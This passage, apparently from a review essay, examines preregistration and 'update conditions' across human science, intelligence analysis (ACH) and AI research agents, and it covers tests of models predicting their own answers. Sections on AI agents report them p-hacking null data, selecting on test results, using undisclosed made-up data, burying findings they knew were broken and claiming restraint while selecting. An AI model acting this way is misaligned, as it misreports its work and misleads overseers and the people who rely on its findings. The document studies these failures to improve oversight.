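These results may disagree partly because scientists often depart from their plans without saying so. In their 2021 paper *Comparing Dream to Reality*, Claesen and colleagues checked 27 studies that the journal *Psychological Science* had published with a preregistration badge. Only two had followed their plans completely. Among the other 25, the authors disclosed every departure in just one study and disclosed none in nine. The changes mostly concerned sample sizes, the rules for excluding participants, and the statistical analysis, which preregistration is meant to settle in advance.

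Goldacre and colleagues found similar problems in medicine. For their COMPare project, published in 2019, they checked 67 clinical trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had promised to report. On average, a paper correctly reported 76% of its promised main outcomes and added about five outcomes without saying they were new. The team wrote 58 letters asking the journals for corrections, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

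Researchers can have good reasons to depart from the plan, such as a broken measuring instrument. But a reader who sees a preregistration badge and doesn't open the plan will assume the authors followed it, so an unenforced plan can make a paper look more trustworthy than it is.

The content of the plan matters too. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. P-hacking shows up in such data as a cluster of results just past the threshold for significance. Preregistered trials showed about as much p-hacking as the rest, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. An economist can register a trial while leaving most of the analysis open, and such a registration does little to limit later choices.

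The evidence is therefore strongest for registered reports, in which other people judge the plan and check the result against it. It is fairly good for complete plans and weak for bare registrations. An AI system that files its update conditions in a log nobody reads has made only a bare registration, like the badge-holders.

### How AI research agents select results

AI agents now carry out data analyses from start to finish and can run another with little extra effort. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A single test, run honestly, would be significant 5% of the time. The agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, about the rate a person would get by picking the best of 15 to 76 independent tests.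 Such a result is almost no evidence of a real effect, because it is at most 1.9 times as likely when the effect is real as when it is zero for the agent that reported significance least often, and at most 1.02 times as likely for the agent that reported it most often.

The request encouraged this by naming no hypothesis and asking for something compelling. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that fully specifying the analysis in the request would prevent the problem but remove the flexibility that makes an agent useful. They propose a remedy that isn't available for human scientists. The researcher resets the agent, reruns it on many subsamples of the data, and measures how much more often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable than it does overall. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value by that ratio corrects for the selection. If an agent picks an analysis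 2.4 times as often when the result is favourable as it does overall, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07.

In their simulations, the correction brought false positives back to nearly 5%. It requires many repeated runs, assumes that the agent's selection habits are stable, and can't correct for a person who rewords the request after seeing the first answer. In their reanalysis of data on immigration and welfare, an agent running on GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Other agents selected strongly while claiming not to.

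Selection can also be built into the software around a model. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two "AI scientist" systems, which take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. Each system makes several attempts at a project, and a built-in scorer selects which attempt to develop or report. Machine-learning researchers are supposed to save the test data for one final measurement and use other data to choose between attempts.

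Luo and colleagues gave each scorer five attempts, ranked from best to worst on the training and validation data, and then swapped the test results so that the worst attempt had the best test score. A scorer that ignored the test results would have made the same choices as before. In The AI Scientist v2, the scorer chose the worst attempt in 49% of 200 trials, up from none before the swap. In Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems also sometimes ran experiments on a small part of the supplied data, or on data they had made up, without disclosing this in their papers.

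These systems used 2025 models, but such selection is hard to detect from outside regardless of the model's age. An AI auditor that read only the finished papers identified this and three related faults with 51% accuracy, no better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%, but it still raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. Whoever enforces a plan therefore needs the record of what the agent did as well as its report.

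Fixing part of the analysis in advance isn't enough either. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets. They fixed a hypothesis and a precise quantity to estimate for each dataset, but varied the model and the attitude that the instructions gave it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher in one dataset, and 66 in another, when the instructions encouraged a p-hacking style of search than when they called the hypothesis implausible. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most biased instructions and 23% of those with neutral ones, but the instructions still shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed. Most of the shift came from telling the model to look for support, while telling it only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

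### Changing the verdict without changing the estimates

An agent biased toward a conclusion can run reasonable analyses and then describe them favourably, without having to find an analysis that produces that conclusion. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) separated the analysis from the description. The test question was whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already studied this question with identical data, and few had concluded that it does.

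Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each analysed the data 20 times under ordinary instructions. Each run produced a plan, a set of estimates and a written conclusion. The researchers then repeated the experiment with an added instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|
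| Claude Code: estimates significant in the predicted direction | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs concluding that the data support the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Claude Code: plans with an explicit rule for the verdict | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Codex: estimates significant in the predicted direction | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Codex: runs concluding that the data support the hypothesis | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
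| Codex: plans with an explicit rule for the verdict | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates barely changed, and the small rise in the first row could be due to chance, but its verdicts reversed. Someone who checked only the statistics would have concluded that the instruction had no effect.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing rules. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Code often wrote down what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Under the biased instruction it did so less often, and of the 12 runs without a rule, at least 10 found support. In a few runs it loosened its rule instead. In one conclusion, it acknowledged that the verdict depended on how the data were summarized, then used a looser summary than the test its plan called for.

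The counts don't show that a written rule protects against this. Under ordinary instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended in support, while two runs without one did. But under the biased instruction, 18 of the 20 runs ended in support, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have done so too. Codex wrote no rules under ordinary instructions, and its verdicts hardly changed when it was told to be biased.

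The failure more likely happened because Claude Code wrote its own rule after reading the biased instruction, and then applied the rule itself. If the researchers had set one rule and applied it to the estimates, the verdicts should have changed little, because the estimates changed little. The study tested only one question and two agents, and Alizadeh and colleagues caution against reading intent into the result, since the agent did more or less what it was told. Telling the agents that they believed in the hypothesis, without asking them to select anything, had no clear effect on their verdicts.

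### Finding the flaw and reporting the result anyway

An agent can disregard contrary evidence even when nobody has told it to favour a conclusion. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, describe an agent that was testing whether a small, interpretable model could predict a building's heating and cooling load better than a deep neural network. The agent reported that the small model's error was 22.4% lower, but the neural network had failed to train. The network explained under 8% of the variation in the data, although the agent had noted that such networks usually explain over 60%.

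In its report's self-review, the agent wrote that the comparison rested on a baseline that was almost certainly broken and that the headline finding was "uninterpretable". It didn't retrain the network or compare the small model with a simple forecast, though either would have taken about one line of code. The abstract still opens with the 22.4% figure.

The case is typical of the 800 research runs that Fei and colleagues collected from eight combinations of model and software. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a serious problem with its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged. It left contrary evidence unaddressed in 60.8% and buried negative results in 78.1%. An AI judge classified the runs. It agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50, but Fei and colleagues don't give its accuracy for each kind of failure, so the percentages are approximate.

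This is partly good news for an overseer. The agent looked for a result that would falsify its claim, found it, and recorded it where anyone could read it, but the finding had no consequence. Fei and colleagues suggest that the software could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, which is roughly what the second round of review does in a registered report.

Agents don't always fail this way. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave five agents a partly misleading hint in a simulated discovery task, and all five rejected the false part on the evidence. But one of them defended its choice of what to measure with a physical argument that its own data contradicted. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model and 3 of 8 with others, agents reached results that looked right through reasoning that failed when conditions changed. Those runs would pass if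 the plan registered only the expected result. To catch them, the agent would also have to register its explanation and a changed condition under which that explanation predicts something different.

### Should AI scientists register their hypotheses?

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that every AI scientist be required to register its hypotheses in a central, machine-readable repository before it starts any simulation or automated laboratory test. They expect automated systems to produce confirming results faster than reviewers can absorb them. They argue that extra work, the usual objection to preregistration, is hardly a problem here because a program can file an entry automatically as a step in the experiment. Registration could then be skipped only by a deliberate decision.

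A complete register would also preserve the failures. If an AI scientist tests 1,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 will look true. A reader who sees only those 50 papers cannot tell that the results arose by chance, but the register would show the other 950 tests. Bisht and colleagues would train later systems on the failures, which published papers mostly leave out. They would also use the spread of registered hypotheses to push those systems towards less familiar ideas. In their own experiment, asking ten different models to extend a materials-science paper produced only about 3.6 distinct hypotheses, while asking one model ten times produced 2.9.

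They argue for the repository but haven't built one, and they concede that getting laboratories to agree on it and use it would be difficult. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes something similar on a smaller scale, a protocol that makes an agent record each hypothesis, its initial degree of belief, the tests, the evidence and the verdict. An agent that only planned its work went from hypotheses to tests to evidence to more hypotheses without ever writing down a revised belief. Under the protocol, the agent links each change of belief to a specific piece of evidence, and in every task some beliefs reversed, in both directions. This record makes the agent's reasoning easier to follow, though it doesn't establish that the revisions were the right size.

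Registration leaves two gaps that matter more for AI agents than for people. The first is that the registered condition may be worthless. In 44.6% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent had set an unreachable condition for disproving its hypothesis. Registering such a condition would not fix it, so somebody has to judge the plan before the work begins, as reviewers do for a registered report.

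The second gap is that a registration's date doesn't show whether the agent had already seen the results. A psychologist who hasn't yet recruited anyone has no results to look at. But an agent working on an existing dataset can run a hundred analyses in an afternoon, choose one, and register its result as a prediction in a genuine, correctly dated entry. To rule this out, the overseer has to withhold the data until the agent has registered its plan, or keep a log of everything the agent ran beforehand.

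Shortly before this proposal, Fa and Culjak published a rival remedy, a standard under which agents mainly search for ways a claim can fail. To show how little one analysis proves, they gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no connection. Both agents succeeded using defensible methods.

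The two results conflict less than they seem to. For every extra 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D, the first agent found a depression score 0.045 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 27. The second found a score 0.005 points higher, with a confidence interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher. That interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to contradict it. Still, one agent reported an association and the other reported none, and preregistering either analysis would not have shown which conclusion to believe.

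Fa and Culjak therefore want every claim to come with the best available attempt to refute it. Such attempts used to take a lot of work, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can produce a refutation just as easily, and reviewers could run their own agents to attack a paper's main claim. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system whose agents design a sequence of tests to falsify a hypothesis while controlling the rate of false positives. It performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in much less time. But POPPER works only on existing databases. Fa and Culjak think that reanalysing the same data cannot settle a question about causes, and that somebody eventually has to run a new experiment, such as giving vitamin D to people chosen at random.

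They are right that a registered plan is only as good as the test in it. But their vitamin D example also counts against relying on refutation alone. The second agent was in effect trying to refute the claim, and it succeeded by choosing methods that favored that result. An agent rewarded for refuting claims has as much reason to select its analyses as one rewarded for supporting them. So an attempt at refutation also needs a plan fixed in advance, including how precise the test must be for a null result to count against the claim.

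### Preregistration by people who study AI agents

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) has a confusingly similar name but makes a different proposal. It argues that human researchers, not the model, should preregister when an AI model is the subject of the experiment. The aim is to stop researchers from adjusting an experiment until the model behaves in an interesting way, which is easy to do because another trial takes seconds and costs pennies.

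Vaccaro demonstrates the risk with anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 versions of one experiment on language models, which varied the model, wording, question and handling of outliers, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick a few versions and report that models from three different families all show the human bias.

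In Vaccaro's template, researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, and how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. They also have to disclose what they tried beforehand, including how many prompts they tested before choosing one. This partly makes up for the fact that a registration date doesn't show what researchers tried earlier, though it relies on their honesty. Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistration works in research on people, where preregistered studies have found smaller effects and more null results, but the comparison of 193 matched pairs found no clear sign of either.

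Researchers can adjust experiments on update conditions in the same way. A researcher who asks a model what would change its mind has to decide how to word the question, whether to ask it before or after the model answers, and how large a change of belief counts as a revision. Each of those choices could determine whether the model appears to do what it said it would.

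## What structured techniques do for intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts can rarely run an experiment, so they must weigh whatever reports reach them. After the September 11 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, reviewers blamed the failures of US intelligence partly on biased analysis, and a 2004 law required the use of structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for reasoning on paper. Three of them come close to having analysts state in advance what would change their minds: the key assumptions check, lists of indicators, and the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA.

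### The techniques applied to one case

Suppose a country has moved 40,000 troops to a neighbour's border. An analyst has to judge whether the troops are there to hold an exercise, to bluff for concessions in talks, or to attack.

In a key assumptions check, the analyst lists the assumptions behind a judgment and asks how well supported each one is. For example, an analyst who judges that military activity is only an exercise may be assuming that a government planning an attack would not have announced manoeuvres in the same place months earlier. That assumption is a crux if the judgment would change without it. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for language models, which sort assumptions into well-supported, reasonable and fragile ones and build alternative explanations from the fragile ones.

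An indicator is a future observation that would support or count against a judgment. If an analyst is judging whether a buildup of tanks is for an exercise or an attack, trains taking the tanks home would point to an exercise, and fresh blood arriving at field hospitals would point to an attack. An indicator becomes an update condition when the analyst also says how the judgment would change.

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) has eight steps. The analyst first lists the hypotheses, which should exclude one another and cover every possibility, and then lists the relevant evidence. In the third step, the analyst draws a matrix and rates how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). In the last step, the analyst identifies indicators that events are taking a different course than expected. ACH doesn't define "inconsistent".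 An analyst could, for example, estimate how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and give −2 below 20%, −1 from 20% to 40%, 0 from 40% to 60%, 1 from 60% to 80%, and 2 above 80%.

| Evidence | Exercise | Bluff | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army announced an exercise here months ago | 2 (90%) | −1 (30%) | −1 (30%) |
| The army has cancelled the units' leave | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 2 (90%) |
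| Field hospitals have moved to the border | 0 (50%) | −1 (30%) | 2 (90%) |
| The units have stockpiled weeks of fuel | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 2 (90%) |
| Diplomats are still attending talks | 1 (70%) | 1 (70%) | 1 (70%) |
| Inconsistency score | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Next, the analyst deletes evidence that doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses, here the row about diplomats. In the fifth step, the analyst adds up the negative ratings in each column and ignores the positive ones. The exercise hypothesis has the least evidence against it, so it ranks as most likely.

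The analyst then checks how much the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence. Without the announcement, the exercise and attack hypotheses would tie at 0, so the conclusion depends on that one row. In the last two steps, the analyst reports the conclusion and names the indicators that would change it.

### What the count leaves out

Bayes' rule gives a different answer from the same percentages. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely and the items are independent, the probability of an attack is 62%, of an exercise 32%, and of a bluff 6%. The cancelled leave, the hospitals and the fuel are each 1.8 times as probable before an attack as before an exercise, so their combined likelihood ratio is 5.8. That outweighs the announcement, which is 3 times as probable before an exercise as before an attack. ACH discards all three items because none is inconsistent with an exercise.

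Heuer based the rule on the idea that evidence can disprove a hypothesis but not confirm it. Popper argued this about universal claims, but a hypothesis such as "These troops are here for an exercise" is about a single case. Hardly any report would refute it outright, so the analyst also needs the supporting evidence.

ACH also ignores base rates. If 80% of similar deployments in the past were exercises, 15% were bluffs and 5% came before attacks, the probability of an exercise rises to 86% and the probability of an attack falls to 10%. The analyst's answer would then be right, but only by luck, because ACH gives the same ranking whatever the base rates are.

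Two analysts who agree on the facts can also reach different answers. A colleague who accepts every percentage in the table but gives −1 to anything below 60% would score the exercise at −3, the bluff at −4 and the attack at −1, and would report that an attack is most likely.

The same arithmetic can turn an indicator into an update condition. Suppose the base rates are the same, and the chance of seeing fresh blood at the hospitals is 2% in an exercise, 10% in a bluff and 70% before an attack. Seeing it should raise the probability of an attack from 10% to 78%. The analyst could record that figure in advance, but ACH only requires them to record which observation to watch for.

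### Experiments with analysts and students

In an early test of ACH at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues found that people gave more weight to new evidence when it supported what they already believed (*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*). ACH reduced this bias only in participants with no professional experience of analysis, while experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with. The study had only 24 participants in four groups, and some of those who were not supposed to use ACH already knew it.

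*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most informative experiment, a randomised trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation who had 14 months' experience on average. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. Half took a half-day course in ACH beforehand and had to use it on the task, while the others took the course afterwards. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 attributes, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, there was a 46% chance that the man belonged to the most likely tribe.

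In the ACH group, 9 of 25 analysts chose that tribe, against 8 of 24 in the other group, and guessing would have done nearly as well. The probabilities they gave were wrong by 26 percentage points on average with ACH and 21 without. Random numbers would have been wrong by 33. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they came to 177% with ACH and 154% without. The analysts who did not use ACH did better on both measures, though both differences could be due to chance. The groups differed more clearly in their use of the tribes' population shares, which only 3 of the 25 ACH users took into account, against 13 of the 25 others.

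ACH did help analysts see which evidence mattered. Their ratings of each attribute's usefulness correlated at 0.68 with its actual usefulness, against 0.17 in the other group. But among ACH users, those who judged usefulness better were hardly more accurate about the tribe. An AI system could similarly name the right evidence in an update condition and then fail to use it properly.

The trial tested ACH as analysts practise it, not quite as Heuer designed it. Only 5 of the 25 ACH users counted inconsistent evidence alone, as their training required, while 19 counted consistent evidence too. The other group also had instructions to consider every hypothesis, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they rejected the alternatives. So the trial compared an eight-step procedure with a brief request for much the same reasoning, and the brief request worked at least as well.

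Supporters of ACH may object that real intelligence problems are much messier than the one in the trial. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should help with a hard one. That is a fair answer about weighing evidence, but the scenario named all four tribes, so the trial could not show whether ACH helps analysts think of a hypothesis they would otherwise have missed.

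Simple arithmetic helped more than the training. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15 and almost eliminated the difference between the groups. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9. Part of the gain from averaging is mechanical, since averaging random numbers reduced their error about as much. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random numbers.

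Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence came from a background check that used words such as "likely" and from two informants of varying reliability. Participants first gave the probability each of these descriptions meant to them, so the researchers could work out what Bayes' rule implied for each person.

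ACH brought no improvement on any measure. Participants were far too cautious with or without it. Their answers were on average 13 percentage points away from 50%, but their own figures implied an average of 33. Some of the cases were mirror images of each other, and answers to these differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a loss of consistency that was not quite statistically significant. ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. An informant they had rated as no better than a coin toss still had about 30% of the influence of one they considered certain to be right.

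Karvetski and Mandel also summarise two related experiments. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence appeared. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) found that people gave less coherent probabilities after using ACH. They also tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, and did so more when the overlap was easier to see.

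Maegherman and colleagues (2020) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) outside intelligence work, with 191 law students. They trained some of the students in ACH and gave the rest only general information about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that might clear a suspect than ones that might incriminate one, and only about a third of the trained students said they had used the ACH matrix.

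The layout of the matrix may be a problem. In a later experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university saw the same evidence in one of three formats. Most of those who saw ACH's layout, with hypotheses in columns, chose the hypothesis that looked better on supporting evidence alone, while most of those who saw the hypotheses in rows chose the one that looked better when contrary evidence was counted too.

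Analysts may also need less correction than Heuer supposed. When the same researchers tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence, and 15% relied on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. Of those who weighed both sides, 98% changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did so, though that group had just nine members.

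### Whether the matrix helps someone else check the work

Another defence of structured techniques is that they leave a record, whether or not they improve accuracy. A matrix lists the evidence an analyst considered and how the analyst interpreted each item. Heuer argued that it could also show exactly where two analysts disagree.

The British trial gives some support to this defence. Dhami and colleagues could compare the final conclusion with the reasoning before it for all 25 ACH users, but for only 16 of the other 25 analysts. The other nine had not scored the evidence in a way that allowed the comparison.

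The conclusions of 9 of the 25 ACH users did not match their own matrices. A reviewer who compares the two will notice the mismatch and can ask about it, but one who assumes the matrix explains the conclusion will be misled about a third of the time. Only one ACH user applied the rating scale consistently, so reviewers also can't assume that −1 means the same thing in every row.

These experiments did not measure the benefit directly, which would require giving reviewers some reports with a matrix and some without, and counting the errors they found. The nearest evidence is a study by Murukannaiah and colleagues (2015), which Dhami and colleagues describe. Twenty students used software for either plain ACH or a version that also prompted them for their premises and presented critical questions. The second group stated their assumptions more explicitly, and their reasoning was easier to repeat.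 The study was small, but it suggests that a matrix alone leaves out much of what a reviewer needs, and that adding something like a key assumptions check may help.

Sharing a matrix doesn't necessarily correct bias either. In a 2008 study, nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in all of them and was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs.

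### Indicators and assumptions have had less testing

Most of this evidence concerns ACH as a whole, so little can be inferred from it about whether it helps to name the observations that would change a judgment. The British trial has some data on that step. Although the instructions required indicators, only 18 of the 25 ACH users gave any. They gave 68 in total, of which 22 might confirm the analyst's conclusion and 19 might disconfirm it. The other 27 could do either, depending on the circumstances.

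Vagueness was the more common fault in these analysts' indicators. The analysts did not mainly choose indicators that would support their views, although confirmation bias predicts they would. The other group's instructions did not mention indicators, so there is no comparison group for these numbers. Because the case was fictional, no indicator ever came true, and the trial could not show whether the analysts would have changed their minds if one had.

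The trial contains even less about assumptions. Fifteen ACH users tested whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed, compared with one analyst in the other group. The training made analysts do this more often, but it didn't improve their conclusions overall.

Dhami and colleagues recommend considering methods with stronger evidence. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested one in 1984, in which people imagine how they would have responded if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way. This made them less likely to dismiss evidence that conflicted with their views. Like an update condition, the method requires people to think through their reaction to a result they don't have.

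### Giving the techniques to language models

Language models can fill in matrices without fatigue, so the techniques might suit them better than people. In *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin argue that a model using news articles to choose between hypotheses should compare the hypotheses systematically, as in ACH, instead of weighing them all in a single pass.

Some results are encouraging. In *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More*, Lee, Kang and Shin asked ten models to identify the culprit in murder mysteries. PRISM, a framework that applies investigators' techniques, consistently did better than general-purpose methods. The mysteries have known answers, so the improvement is in accuracy.

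The largest test gave mixed results. In July 2026, Zhong and colleagues published a benchmark of 988 cases drawn from scientific papers, company filings, reports on computer failures and accident investigations. They removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Each model worked once without help and once with a library of 12 techniques to choose from, including ACH and an assumptions check. An AI judge compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings. Experts who judged 1,500 of the pairs ranked the models in nearly the same order, though agreement was weaker in biomedicine.

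Nine models improved with the techniques and six got worse, for an average change of almost zero. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost nearly 60. The gap between the best and worst models was about 340 points. Across all 15 models, a model's initial strength did not predict whether the techniques would help it.

The kind of case mattered more. The ratings for each field give these averages:

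| | Finance, computer failures and accidents | Biomedicine, machine learning and social science |
|---|---|---|
| Average change with the techniques | +25 points | −25 points |
| Models that improved | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

The techniques helped with investigations, the kind of work they come from. The form of the answer may also explain the difference between the investigative and scientific cases. Models could propose several hypotheses in the investigative cases but only one in the scientific cases, where a method for comparing several may have been a distraction.

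Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' reasoning. In several cases, a model using the techniques found a range of plausible explanations but submitted only a few, which is another reason for an overseer to log discarded drafts.

The benchmark provides little evidence about update conditions in particular. The judge assessed whether hypotheses were well grounded and useful, not whether they turned out to be true. The models chose their own techniques, so the overall ratings don't isolate the effect of ACH or of the assumptions check. The library did not include indicators.

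Other developers use a matrix to find the question that would settle a disagreement. *GroundWork* (2026) describes software in which an analyst and a language model compare competing claims. In its example, the analyst enters two opposed five-year judgments about dependence on China for magnets. The matrix shows that most of the evidence fits both. From the matrix and the sources, the analyst can see that the answer depends on whether the home country and its allies can expand processing and manufacturing fast enough. Later production figures could resolve this crux. The example is an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the software finds a crux.

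*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system that looks for the causes of software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles. Several AI agents investigate each fault separately, and each must submit one falsifiable statement of the cause, what that statement predicts, and at least one piece of evidence against it. An agent that finds no such evidence must say so. It could say this without looking, but an engineer who later found contrary evidence in the logs would know that the agent had missed it.

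## Whether a model can say what would change its answer

A model's statement of what would change its answer is only as reliable as its ability to predict its own behavior. Researchers test this ability by asking a model which change to its input would have changed its answer. They then edit the input that way, give it to a copy of the model that has not seen the prediction, and check whether the answer changes.

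These tests alter the case before the model answers, so they measure whether it can identify what its answer depends on, not how it revises a conclusion when new evidence arrives.

### Naming the smallest change

Suppose a model judges that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. His doctor asks what would have to be different for the model to predict low risk, and it replies that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce two requirements. The reply should be valid, meaning the model does predict low risk at 110, and minimal, meaning no smaller change would have worked. If the model would also predict low risk at 130, the reply gives the doctor a poor idea of how close the patient is to the model's threshold.

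Validity is easy to check, but minimality is hard, because there are endless ways to alter a text. Mayne and colleagues therefore used tasks with so few features that they could test the model on every possible case. In one, the model was given a person's age and education and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are only 1,920 combinations. Once a model had classified them all, the researchers knew exactly where its answer switched. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, had four features each.

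When the seven models could propose any change they liked, nearly all their changes worked, including an average of 97% on the income task. But the changes were far larger than necessary. When o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had to change a house's features so that it would price the house above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet.

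The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work. Average validity on the income task fell to 36%, because the models now usually stopped short of the point where their answer switched. The few changes that did work were close to the smallest possible, but no model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task. The results for o3 are typical:

| o3's proposed changes | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
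|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice: average overshoot | 16% | 42% | 50% |
| Free choice: exactly the smallest change | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Asked for the smallest: average overshoot when valid | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Asked for the smallest: exactly the smallest change | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

An overshoot of 100% would mean going from one extreme of the possible cases to the other. When o3 could choose any change, all of its changes were valid, but when it had to find the smallest one, only about 40% were.

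Neither kind of reply is useful to an overseer. An overseer learns almost nothing from hearing that the model would price a house above $1.5 million if the house were as big as the options allow, because that is true of any sensible model. The memory-leak agent's promise to drop its theory if memory use fell steadily for a week is trivial in the same way.

A reply is worse than the trivial one if the change it names is too small to alter the model's prediction. If the model names a blood pressure of 128 but would still predict high risk there, the doctor may conclude that the patient is a borderline case, or aim treatment at a number that wouldn't change the prediction. The reply also looks more informative than the trivial one, because the change it names is precise and small. The overseer can't tell that it is wrong without running the model on the altered case.

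Mayne and colleagues tested other explanations for the models' failures. The models' answers might have been too unstable to predict, so the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B. Of its failed changes, 91% failed under every wording. Some of the weaker models had trouble comparing the sizes of changes, but o3 picked the closest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials. Llama did no better when the researchers reworded the request in 20 ways or measured size in three other ways.

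The missing step seems to have been self-prediction. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on the house prices. The model compared candidate changes competently, but it treated the question as one about some other model's rule and never considered what its own answer would be. When the researchers instructed it to predict its own answer to each candidate, validity rose only from 21% to 23%. They point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for predicting how it would behave in a separate conversation.

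These models date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones might do better. But among them, the more capable models had no clear advantage. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), however, found in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that larger models did better with text. They asked ten open models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews and pairs of sentences, and then to edit each text slightly so that their own classification would change. The share of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

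The difference probably comes from the tasks. A film review contains words such as "terrible" that obviously determine the verdict, and a model can replace them with "great". A description of a 41-year-old with a bachelor's degree doesn't show the age at which the model's answer would switch. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how much of the text an edit left intact, not whether a smaller edit would have been enough. A large model may therefore be able to identify which part of a case matters but not how much of it would have to change.

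In a more elaborate version of the request, the model first identified the main reasons for its answer and then edited those parts of the text. These edits were smaller and matched more of the words that human annotators had marked as important, but they flipped the model's answer less often. An overseer who asks for reasons first may likewise get a condition that sounds more sensible but is less accurate.

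### Judging a change that someone else proposes

An overseer can make the task easier by proposing the change and asking only whether it would alter the model's answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes this among nine types of question about a model's own behaviour. Other types require the model to say which of three edits is most likely to flip its answer, which part of a prompt matters most, how likely it is to answer correctly, or what edit would change its output. The researchers find the correct answer to each question by running the model several times on the original and altered prompts.

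Raw accuracy can mislead because a model that changes its answer in only 5% of cases can be right 95% of the time by always predicting that its answer will stay the same. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract from the model's score the score of a dummy predictor, which uses the model's overall behavior but ignores the particular case. They call the difference skill. A skill of zero means that the model's statements about itself predict its behavior no better than the overall pattern does.

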